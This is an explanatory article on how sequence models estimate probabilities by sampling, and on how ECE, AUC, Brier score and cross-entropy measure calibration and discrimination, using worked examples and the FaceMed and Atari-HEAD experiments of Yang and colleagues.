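# Calibration and discrimination in learned sequence probabilities: how ECE, AUC, Brier score and cross-entropy change during training

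## What does it mean to learn the probability of a sequence?

A sequence model gives the probability of each entry in a sequence, given the entries before it and any input. The entries may be the words of a text, the weather at successive time steps, or a person's state of health year by year. The input, if there is one, may be a question or a medical scan. Most current sequence models are neural networks, and language models are the best-known kind. A sequence model can also generate hundreds of different continuations from the same starting point, and the share of them in which an event happens is an estimate of that event's probability.

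Estimates of a sequence's probability can fail in two ways. They may not separate likely cases from unlikely ones (poor discrimination), or they may not match how often the event really happens (poor calibration). Training can improve discrimination while damaging calibration, and most of what follows is about how and why this happens.

### One entry at a time

The starting point is the chain rule of probability. For an input $x$ and a sequence $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$,

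$$P(y_1,\dots,y_\ell \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{\ell}P(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a healthy person has a 0.9 chance of staying healthy for another year and a 0.1 chance of falling ill. The chance that the next three years run "healthy, healthy, ill" is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. Models that compute a sequence's probability as a product like this are called autoregressive, because each new entry depends on the earlier ones. The product gives the sequence's probability exactly. For any distribution over sequences, some next-entry predictor reproduces it exactly (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*), though training may not find that predictor.

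At each step the network outputs one unrestricted number for every value the next entry could take. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Logits of 2, 0 and −1 for healthy, ill and dead give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Doubling all three logits keeps the states in the same order but changes the probabilities to about 98%, 2% and 0.2%. So a network can make much more confident predictions just by producing larger logits.

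### Training on the true past, sampling without it

During training, the network receives the input and the true earlier entries of a real sequence. Researchers call this use of the true earlier entries "teacher forcing". An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the entry that came next. Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum with one term per entry. The negative of that sum, averaged over the training sequences, is the cross-entropy loss.

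In use, there is no true past to supply. The network produces probabilities for the first entry, a random draw picks a value, and that value becomes the past for the second entry, and so on. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) warned that, because of this mismatch, an early mistake can carry a model into situations it never met in training. This problem is now called exposure bias. *Beyond Resolution* (2026), a paper on regional climate modelling, nevertheless describes teacher forcing as still common in autoregressive emulators, which are learned stand-ins for physical simulations.

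The training loss never directly scores the probability a patient wants. It scores the prediction for year 50 given the true record of years 1 to 49, but the patient asks about year 50 given only what the doctor can observe today.

Teacher forcing can also fail in a more basic way. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must list the steps of the one path that reaches a given goal. During training, the model sees the true previous step, so it can predict every step after the first with a simple lookup. Only the first step requires finding out which path leads to the goal, and the lookups remove most of the training signal for learning to do that. Both architectures they tested failed, although the task is easy to solve by working backwards from the goal.

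An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, and training usually takes many epochs. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction*, trained each of their models for 200 epochs. Researchers evaluate a trained model on test data, which are sequences held back from training. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in the test data.

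When outcomes are uncertain, a network can memorise which ones happened to occur in its training data. For example, two patients might have nearly identical scans, but one died and the other survived. The right estimate of the risk of death may be about 50% for both, but a large network can lower its training loss by using an irrelevant difference between the scans to move one estimate towards 1 and the other towards 0. Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Deep Probability Estimation*. Their networks were well calibrated early in training, but eventually memorised the outcomes, and their probabilities collapsed to 0 or 1.

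### Counting sampled histories

The chain rule gives the probability of any sequence, but we still sample because there are too many sequences to sum over. With three possible states and 100 time steps, there are 3^100 sequences, which is more than 10^47 (Yang et al.). Computing the probability of one sequence takes about a hundred multiplications, but the probability of being ill in year 100 is the sum over all 3^99 sequences that end in illness.

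The exception is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. It is then enough to carry three probabilities forward from year to year, and the calculation fits on a sheet of paper. A neural sequence model generally uses the entire past, so this shortcut doesn't work for it.

The Monte Carlo method replaces the sum with a count. Draw $M$ sequences from the model for the same input $x$, and write $\hat y_i^{(m)}$ for entry $i$ of the $m$-th one. The marginal probability, that entry $i$ has value $a$ given the input only, is approximately the share of sequences in which it does:

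$$P(Y_i=a\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\{\hat y_i^{(m)}=a\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ stands for 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. For the conditional probability, where the value of another entry $j$ is also given, the count runs only over sequences that meet the condition:

$$P(Y_i=a\mid Y_j=b,\,x)\approx\frac{\sum_m \mathbb 1\{\hat y_i^{(m)}=a,\ \hat y_j^{(m)}=b\}}{\sum_m \mathbb 1\{\hat y_j^{(m)}=b\}}.$$

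Here are ten invented histories for one person, as a model might generate them.

| History | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 2 | healthy | healthy | ill | ill | dead |
| 3 | healthy | healthy | healthy | ill | ill |
| 4 | healthy | ill | ill | dead | dead |
| 5 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
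| 6 | healthy | ill | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 7 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | ill |
| 8 | healthy | ill | ill | ill | dead |
| 9 | healthy | healthy | ill | healthy | healthy |
| 10 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

Three of the ten histories end in death, so the marginal probability of being dead in year 5 is 3/10, or 30%. If the person is ill in year 2, only histories 4, 6 and 8 fit. Two of those three end in death, so the conditional probability is 2/3, about 67%.

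The same ten histories can be used to answer questions nobody had in mind when the model was trained. For example, seven of them contain illness, so the chance of falling ill at some point is 70%. Adding up the yearly probabilities of being ill would give an impossible 120%, because the same person can be ill in several years. Weather forecasters face the same problem with their ensembles, which are sets of parallel simulations of the coming days. *Consideration of Probability*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the example of a 40% chance of rain in one period and 20% in the next. The chance of rain in at least one of them could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and forecasters can find it only by counting the simulations in which it rains in either period.

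With only ten samples, the estimate moves in steps of 10 points, and its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$) is about 14 points for a true value of 30%. With 100 samples, the number Yang and colleagues used, the standard error falls below 5 points. The conditional estimate is even less reliable because it was based on only three histories, and if no history had included illness in year 2, it could not have been computed.

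The risk of a rare event is hard to estimate by sampling. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) considers an outcome that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient at ten times that risk will still show no events in 100 simulated futures about nine times out of ten, and will then get the same estimated risk as most other patients, zero. One of the paper's alternatives generates futures in which the outcome cannot occur, records the probability $p_t$ that the model would have given the outcome at each step, and takes $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$ as the risk for that future. Each future then contributes a probability instead of a yes or no. Across 11 medical outcomes, this estimator and a related one matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary samples while generating 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer entries at the median.

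All of this reduces only sampling error. More samples bring the estimate closer to the probability implied by the model, which is still wrong if the model is miscalibrated.

### The likeliest sequence and the probability of an event

Much work on sequence models aims to find a single best output, such as the best translation of a sentence. Bengio and colleagues note that finding it exactly takes too much computation because there are so many possible sequences, so practitioners keep a short list of promising partial sequences and extend those. A single best output tells you more when the input leaves few plausible alternatives. In Bengio and colleagues' experiments, a model that parsed sentences into grammatical trees had a perplexity of 1.1, meaning roughly that it chose among 1.1 equally likely options at each step. An image captioning model had a perplexity of about 7.

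When the future is uncertain, the most likely sequence can be a badly misleading forecast. One of the datasets in Yang and colleagues contains simulated people aged 40 to 80 who each year keep their current state, healthy or ill, with probability 0.9 and switch with probability 0.1. Everyone starts healthy. Over 20 such steps, the most likely history is staying healthy throughout, with a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. Any particular history with one switch is one-ninth as likely. Yet the probability of being ill at the end is about 49%, because many individually unlikely histories end in illness. A forecast based on the most likely history would therefore predict good health for someone who is almost as likely to be ill. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) makes the more general point that optimisation needs only the most probable regions, while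 sampling must also reproduce how much weight each region carries.

Better data or a bigger network would not remove this kind of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues contrast it with ordinary image classification, where a picture either shows a cat or does not, whereas two patients with identical scans can have different outcomes. In their example, two groups of equal size have a 25% and a 75% chance of the event. A model that gives exactly those probabilities is perfect, but the best yes-or-no predictions based on them are right only 75% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good the probabilities are.

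### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a probability of 70% happen. It discriminates well when it gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because the forecast matches how often it rains. But the forecast is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure* (2014), a weather-forecasting paper, uses the same kind of constant forecast, equal to the long-run frequency, as the baseline that an informative forecast has to beat. A second forecaster, who announces 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one, discriminates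 perfectly, because the two numbers always distinguish wet days from dry ones. However, these probabilities are miscalibrated, since it never rains on the days given a 60% chance.

### Who needs the numbers to be right

Weather services have sampled possible futures the longest, and they now use learned models too. GenCast, a machine-learning weather model, learned the distribution of the next time step given the previous two. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how it builds its ensemble by sampling trajectories independently. Another use is modelling behaviour, as when Yang and colleagues predict what a video-game player will do next from a single screenshot.

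*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) describes a model trained on the health records of about 400,000 people in the UK. The model predicts rates for more than 1,000 diseases and can sample whole future health histories. In *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data*, Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026) simulated the next seven days 256 times from each of 103,579 moments in hospital patients' records. The ratio of observed to predicted events was close to 1 for all eight outcomes they tested, with no correction afterwards. That ratio measures calibration only on average, but their calibration curves were also close to the ideal line. Sampled probabilities can therefore be well calibrated, at least in one hospital and over a week.

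Discrimination alone is enough for some users. A clinic with fifty places to fill, for example, only needs to know which fifty patients are at highest risk. But most decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds a threshold, which is set by the costs involved. If a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the loss exceeds $C/L$. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of women with an ovarian tumour, for whom doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If patients with a stated probability of 10% really had a 3% chance of cancer, operating on them would mean about 32 unnecessary operations for each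 necessary one. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold.

Real models can also discriminate almost equally well but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, checked on 2 million patients. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

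## What do ECE, AUC, Brier score and cross-entropy each measure?

The two heart-disease models had almost the same AUC, yet one would have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment. AUC measures discrimination and is unaffected by calibration. ECE measures calibration, and a model that doesn't discriminate at all can still have a perfect ECE. The Brier score and cross-entropy depend on both calibration and discrimination. Yang and colleagues report all four measures. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC, ECE and the Brier score to follow language models through training. The predicted event is that the model's answer to a factual question is correct.

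The differences between the four metrics are easiest to see in a small example. As in the example from Liu and colleagues, half of the inputs are high-risk, with a 75% chance of the event, and half are low-risk, with a 25% chance. We compare two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

The early checkpoint sorts 80% of each group correctly. It gives a probability of 0.65 to the inputs it sorts as high-risk and 0.35 to the others. Both match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the inputs given 0.65 are high-risk and 20% are low-risk, so their observed frequency is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The late checkpoint sorts every input correctly but is overconfident, giving 0.95 and 0.05 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. We assume the test set is large enough to ignore sampling error.

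### AUC

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of events above the threshold against the share of non-events above it. In radiology, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, showed that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. With $n_1$ cases in which the event happened and $n_0$ in which it did not,

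$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbb 1\{p_i>p_j\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1\{p_i=p_j\}\Big).$$

At the early checkpoint, 65% of the events have the higher score, and so do 35% of the non-events. A random pair of one event and one non-event is in the right order with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 and tied with probability 0.455. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.4225 + 0.2275 = 0.65. The same calculation for the late checkpoint gives 0.75, which is the highest AUC any model could reach here, because even a perfect model can't predict which high-risk inputs will have the event.

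A strictly increasing transformation $g$ of the scores leaves AUC unchanged. Every term in the sum stays the same, because $g(p_i)>g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i>p_j$, and $g(p_i)=g(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i=p_j$. The late checkpoint would therefore have an AUC of 0.75 whether it gave 0.95 and 0.05, 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.51 and 0.49.

With several classes, Yang and colleagues compute one AUC per class, treating that class as the event and all others as the non-event, and average them to get the macro AUC. The invariance still holds if we transform each class's scores separately, but it can fail if we rescale the logits. Suppose one patient has probabilities of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 for healthy, ill and dead, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. Doubling all the logits changes their probabilities of being healthy to about 0.50 and 0.57, so the second patient now ranks above the first. With three or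 more classes, a change in confidence alone can therefore move the macro AUC a little.

### ECE and the reliability diagram

To measure calibration, we need to compare probabilities with frequencies, and a frequency requires a group of cases. The usual method sorts the predictions into $B$ bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, with average probability $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, then

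$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\big|.$$

Liu et al. and Yang et al. use bins that each hold the same number of predictions, which makes ECE a plain average of the gaps. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins and tends to be too high when data is limited.

The early checkpoint has an ECE of 0, because the event occurs for 65% of the inputs given 0.65 and 35% of those given 0.35. The late checkpoint has an ECE of 0.20, because both of its probabilities are off by 20 percentage points. A model that gave 0.5 to every input would also have an ECE of 0, since the event occurs for half of all inputs, but its AUC would be only 0.5.

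A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis, observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The early checkpoint has points at (0.35, 0.35) and (0.65, 0.65). The late checkpoint has points at (0.05, 0.25) and (0.95, 0.75), so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal, which is the typical sign of overconfidence. The constant model has a single point, in the middle of the diagonal.

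A reliability diagram can change a lot with the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative determines the bins from the data. It sorts the forecasts in increasing order and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency would otherwise go down as the forecast goes up. For the European weather centre's ensemble, this put all forecasts between about 17% and 38% in one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and all those between about 40% and 81% in another, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

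With several classes, most papers check calibration only for the class with the highest probability. Yang and colleagues, for example, call that probability the model's confidence and compare it with how often the top class is correct. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) distinguishes this from full calibration, which requires the probabilities of all classes to be right. Suppose a model gives a group of patients probabilities of 0.6 for healthy, 0.3 for ill and 0.1 for dead, and the actual frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top-class ECE is zero, although these patients are three times as likely to die as the model predicts.

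### Brier score, cross-entropy and proper scoring rules

The Brier score and cross-entropy compare each prediction directly with its outcome, so they need no bins. For an event with outcome $y$ (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and predicted probability $p$, the two scores are

$$\text{Brier}=(p-y)^2,\qquad \text{cross-entropy}=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

averaged over all cases. For $K$ classes, $y_k$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest, and the scores are

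$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)^2,\qquad \text{cross-entropy}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_k\ln p_k .$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and cross-entropy. The cross-entropy formula is the same for two classes as for a single event, but summing the Brier score over two classes counts the error twice, once for the event and once for its absence. Yang and colleagues average over the classes instead. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

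The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If an event has a 75% chance and the score is the absolute error $|p-y|$, reporting 0.75 gives an expected error of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Reporting 1 gives an expected error of 0.25, so a forecaster would score better by claiming false certainty. The share of wrong yes-or-no predictions is proper but not strictly proper, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, because it depends only on which side of one half the probability is on. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026)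 shows that AUC need not be proper at all.

To see why the Brier score is strictly proper, let $q$ be the true probability. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster has no influence on the second term, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. For cross-entropy, the expected score is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)=\underbrace{q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}\ \underbrace{-\,q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)}_{H(q)}.$$

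The first part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one and is zero only when $p=q$. The second part, $H(q)$, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is even to someone who knows $q$.

### Calibration error plus refinement error

In practice nobody knows $q$ for each input, but the same two equations work with an observed frequency in its place. Take all inputs to which a model gives the same probability $p$, and let $c$ be the share of them in which the event happens. The average Brier score within this group is $(p-c)^2+c(1-c)$. Averaging over all groups gives

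$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(p-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[c(1-c)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

For cross-entropy, the calibration error is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)$ and the refinement error is the average of $H(c)$. The calibration error is zero when every probability $p$ matches its frequency $c$. The refinement error is low when the frequencies are close to 0 or 1, which happens when the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

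According to Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Sanders introduced this two-part split for the Brier score in 1963, and Murphy introduced a three-part version in 1973. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. His derivation follows the same steps. Write $s(p,q)$ for the expected score of the prediction $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. The divergence is $d(p,q)=s(p,q)-s(q,q)$, which is what a forecaster loses by reporting $p$ instead of $q$, and the entropy is $e(q)=s(q,q)$. Grouping the cases by prediction then gives

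$$\mathbb E[\text{score}]=\mathbb E[d(p,c)]+\mathbb E[e(c)].$$

With several classes, $p$ and $c$ are lists of probabilities. The divergence is the squared distance between the two lists for the Brier score, and $\sum_k c_k\ln(c_k/p_k)$ for cross-entropy.

In Murphy's version, the refinement error is split further and equals uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event, and resolution is how much the model's groupings improve on that score. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.25, and the resolution is 0.0225 for the early checkpoint and 0.0625 for the late one. Since uncertainty depends only on the data, resolution rises by as much as refinement error falls. Resolution is also called "sharpness" or "discrimination".

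Here are all the numbers for the example. The last row is the late checkpoint after replacing 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.05 with 0.25.

| Model | AUC | ECE | Brier = calibration + refinement | Cross-entropy = calibration + refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 = 0 + 0.2500 | 0.693 = 0 + 0.693 |
| Early checkpoint | 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 = 0 + 0.2275 | 0.647 = 0 + 0.647 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.2275 = 0.0400 + 0.1875 | 0.787 = 0.225 + 0.562 |
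| Late, recalibrated | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 = 0 + 0.1875 | 0.562 = 0 + 0.562 |

The Brier score is the same at both checkpoints because the model's refinement error fell by 0.04 and its calibration error rose by 0.04. Someone who tracked only the Brier score during training would miss both changes.

Bröcker's theory allows for this. The late checkpoint's predictions contain all the information in the early checkpoint's, because we could imitate the early checkpoint by taking the late one's output, switching the group at random 20% of the time and reporting 0.65 or 0.35. If two forecasts are calibrated, the one that is more informative in this sense never has a worse expected score. This isn't guaranteed for miscalibrated forecasts, because poor calibration can outweigh the advantage of better information.

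Poor calibration can raise the Brier score by more than good discrimination lowers it. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, the forecaster who says 90% before wet days and 60% before dry ones has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.255, which is worse than the 0.21 of the forecaster who says 30% every morning. The first forecaster's refinement error is zero because her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, so all of her 0.255 is calibration error.

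Refinement error and AUC both measure discrimination, but only AUC depends on whether higher-risk inputs get higher predictions. If the late checkpoint gave 0.05 to the high-risk inputs and 0.95 to the low-risk ones, its AUC would drop to 0.25. Its refinement error would still be 0.1875, because the predictions would separate the two groups as well as before.

### What the best recalibration would remove

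Berta and colleagues give the two parts a more practical meaning. Suppose that we may replace each of a model's probabilities with any other number, but must treat all inputs with the same probability alike. The best replacement for $p$ is the observed frequency $c$. This removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error as it was. If $f$ is the model and $g$ is the replacement rule, then

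$$\text{refinement error}=\min_g\,\text{loss}(g\circ f),\qquad \text{calibration error}=\text{loss}(f)-\min_g\,\text{loss}(g\circ f).$$

Calibration error is therefore the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove, and refinement error is the loss that would remain.

We can therefore measure the two errors by recalibrating the model on held-out data. The drop in loss is the calibration error, and the loss that remains is the refinement error. Berta and colleagues recalibrate with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, the temperature. In the example, a temperature of about 2.68 turns the late checkpoint's 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.75 and 0.25. Real miscalibration is rarely so regular, and whatever temperature scaling can't fix counts as refinement error. A more flexible method could fix more, but it could also overfit the held-out data.

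The two checkpoints are equally far from the true probabilities, with a mean squared error of 0.04 each. The late checkpoint is off by 0.20 on every input, which gives 0.20² = 0.04. The early checkpoint is off by 0.10 on the 80% of inputs it sorts correctly and by 0.40 on the rest, which gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.04. Recalibration would remove all of the late checkpoint's error but none of the early checkpoint's. The early checkpoint's error is what Berta and colleagues call grouping loss, which comes from giving the same number to inputs with different true probabilities. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that calibration curves can't reveal this loss of information, so the early checkpoint's reliability diagram is perfect despite the error.

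The Brier scores tie because the predictions have the same mean squared distance from the true probabilities. Applied to each input separately, the earlier equation shows that the expected Brier score equals this distance plus a constant that depends only on the data. Liu and colleagues compared several training methods on simulated data with known probabilities and found that the Brier score was highly correlated with the true error, while AUC and ECE were not. This is a good reason to report the Brier score on real data, where the true probabilities are unknown.

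ECE fits into the split less neatly because it averages the absolute gap $|p-c|$, whereas the Brier score's calibration error averages the squared gap. For the late checkpoint, the ECE of 0.20 is the square root of the squared version, 0.04, only because the gap is the same everywhere. If there were no gap on half of the inputs and a gap of 0.40 on the other half, ECE would still be 0.20, but the squared version would double to 0.08. Chidambaram and Ge prove that only the squared version comes from a split of this kind. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that ordinary ECE can also be read as the gain from the best recalibration, but they had to use a loss function that changes with each prediction.

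*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that the square of ECE is never larger than the Brier score's calibration error, which is never larger than the Brier score itself. A low Brier score therefore rules out a very high ECE, but a low ECE does not guarantee a low Brier score.

Chidambaram and Ge showed that a low ECE can be misleading. They took a widely used image classifier that was right on 85% of test images and had an ECE of 9.4%. Then they replaced its confidence on every image with one constant, the classifier's accuracy on a separate set of images. Accuracy on the test images didn't change, and ECE fell to 0.18%, compared with 2.6% for temperature scaling. But the confidence could no longer be used to tell which answers were likely to be wrong. Cross-entropy rose from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275,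 while temperature scaling improved both. Several influential calibration papers report mainly accuracy and ECE, and by those two measures the constant would have looked better than temperature scaling.

### How the two scores treat confident errors

The Brier score and cross-entropy are both strictly proper, but they rank the late checkpoint differently. Its Brier score equals the early checkpoint's and is better than the constant model's 0.25. Its cross-entropy of 0.787 is the worst in the table, compared with 0.693 for the constant model.

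The Brier score and cross-entropy treat confident mistakes differently. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.95 and it doesn't happen, the Brier score for that case is 0.90 and the cross-entropy is 3.0. At a probability of 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, but the cross-entropy rises to 6.9. The Brier score for an event cannot exceed 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

Enough overconfidence would cancel the late checkpoint's advantage in sorting inputs by risk, and how much it takes depends on the score. Suppose the late checkpoint gives $p$ to the high-risk inputs and $1-p$ to the low-risk ones. Its cross-entropy becomes worse than the early checkpoint's once $p$ passes about 0.90, and worse than the constant model's at about 0.92. Its Brier score becomes worse than the early checkpoint's only above 0.95, and equals the constant model's only when $p$ reaches 1,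 where its cross-entropy is infinite.

Cross-entropy suits users for whom a confident mistake would be disastrous, while the Brier score suits those whose losses are limited. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites Merkle and Steyvers, who showed that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. It also warns against using either score as a direct measure of calibration, since a complex model can reach a low loss by being accurate rather than well calibrated.

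Infinite cross-entropy is a practical problem when probabilities are estimated by sampling. A rare event may be missing from all the samples, which makes its estimated probability zero and the cross-entropy infinite if the event happens. Yang and colleagues define cross-entropy by the training loss formula, which uses the softmax probabilities directly, and these are never exactly zero. By that definition, it scores each entry given the true earlier entries, while their other three metrics score probabilities estimated from sampled sequences.

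## What happens to the four metrics as a sequence model trains?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, AUC tended to rise during training while ECE got worse. The trained models were miscalibrated on all six datasets, mainly because they were overconfident. On five of the six, their 90% intervals for the time until an event contained the true time in less than half of the test cases. Yang and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but the figures below are from the October 2024 preprint.

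### Simulated patients and recorded players

One dataset, FaceMed, pairs real photographs from UTKFace, a collection of faces with known ages, with simulated health histories. Each history gives a person's state (healthy, ill or dead) every year for the next 100 years. Everyone starts healthy, and nothing changes before age 40. From 40 to 80, people have a 10% chance each year of switching between healthy and ill. After 80, a healthy person has a 40% chance of falling ill each year, while an ill person has a 10% chance of recovering and a 20% chance of dying. The simulated people age each year, so a history that begins at 30 can pass through all of these stages.

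The model receives only the photograph, so it must estimate the person's age from the face. Even the exact age would not be enough to predict the history, because the transitions are random. But anyone who knows the rules can calculate the true probability of each state in each year and compare the model's probabilities with it directly, instead of relying on outcomes.

The other five datasets come from Atari-HEAD, a collection of recordings of people playing Atari video games. The games paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so each recorded action belongs to a known screen. The input is one screenshot, and the sequence is the player's actions from then until they next scored. Each entry has 19 possible values, including moving left, firing, and a value that marks the end of the sequence. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots at sharks and enemy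 submarines. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze-like city, robbing banks and avoiding the police. The other games are River Raid, H.E.R.O. and Road Runner.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for the games, because each recording contains only what one player did once. Another player looking at the same screen might do something different, and so might the same player on another occasion.

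Each entry covers two to four frames, or 0.03 to 0.07 seconds of play. Players took an average of 1.0 seconds to score in Seaquest and 2.6 seconds in Road Runner, the slowest of the five games. Yang and colleagues padded every sequence with "end" values to a fixed length of 200 or 300 entries. The average Seaquest sequence fills only about 20 of its 200 entries, so padding makes up a large part of what the metrics average over.

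FaceMed has about 16,600 training histories. Four of the games have roughly 100,000 training sequences each, and Road Runner has about 239,000. Between 10% and 13% of each dataset was test data.

### A small network and 200 epochs

The model uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, to turn the picture into a list of 256 numbers. This list becomes the starting memory of a single-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one entry at a time. At each step, the LSTM takes the previous entry and its current memory, updates its fixed-size memory, and outputs the logits for the next entry, three for FaceMed and 19 for the games.

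Yang and colleagues trained this model with teacher forcing and the standard cross-entropy loss. They used batches of 256 sequences, a constant learning rate (which sets the size of parameter updates), and no weight decay (a common technique for keeping parameters small). They also trained versions with a penalty on large logits, and these were better calibrated.

The 200 epochs amounted to about 13,000 updates on FaceMed and about 82,000 on Seaquest. With so many passes over the same data, and nothing in the basic training set-up to discourage large logits, the network could easily memorise which outcomes happened to occur.

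They trained each model three times and reported the mean and standard error of the three runs.

### How the metrics cover a whole sequence

The probabilities for each test picture come from 100 sampled sequences. Yang and colleagues calculate each metric separately for each entry, using all the test pictures, and then average over the entries. In FaceMed, for example, the reported ECE is the mean of the ECEs for year 1, year 2, and so on.

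An average like this can hide where in the sequence the errors occur. An ECE of 0.10 might mean that the probabilities are off by 10 percentage points in every year, or that they are off by 40 points in the first quarter of the sequence and perfectly calibrated afterwards.

For the conditional probabilities, Yang and colleagues chose one condition per dataset. In FaceMed, the condition is that the person is healthy in the first year. In the games, it is that the player's first action is the most common one in the training data, which is doing nothing in Seaquest, River Raid and H.E.R.O., moving right in Bank Heist, and moving left in Road Runner. The metrics cover only the test sequences that meet the condition.

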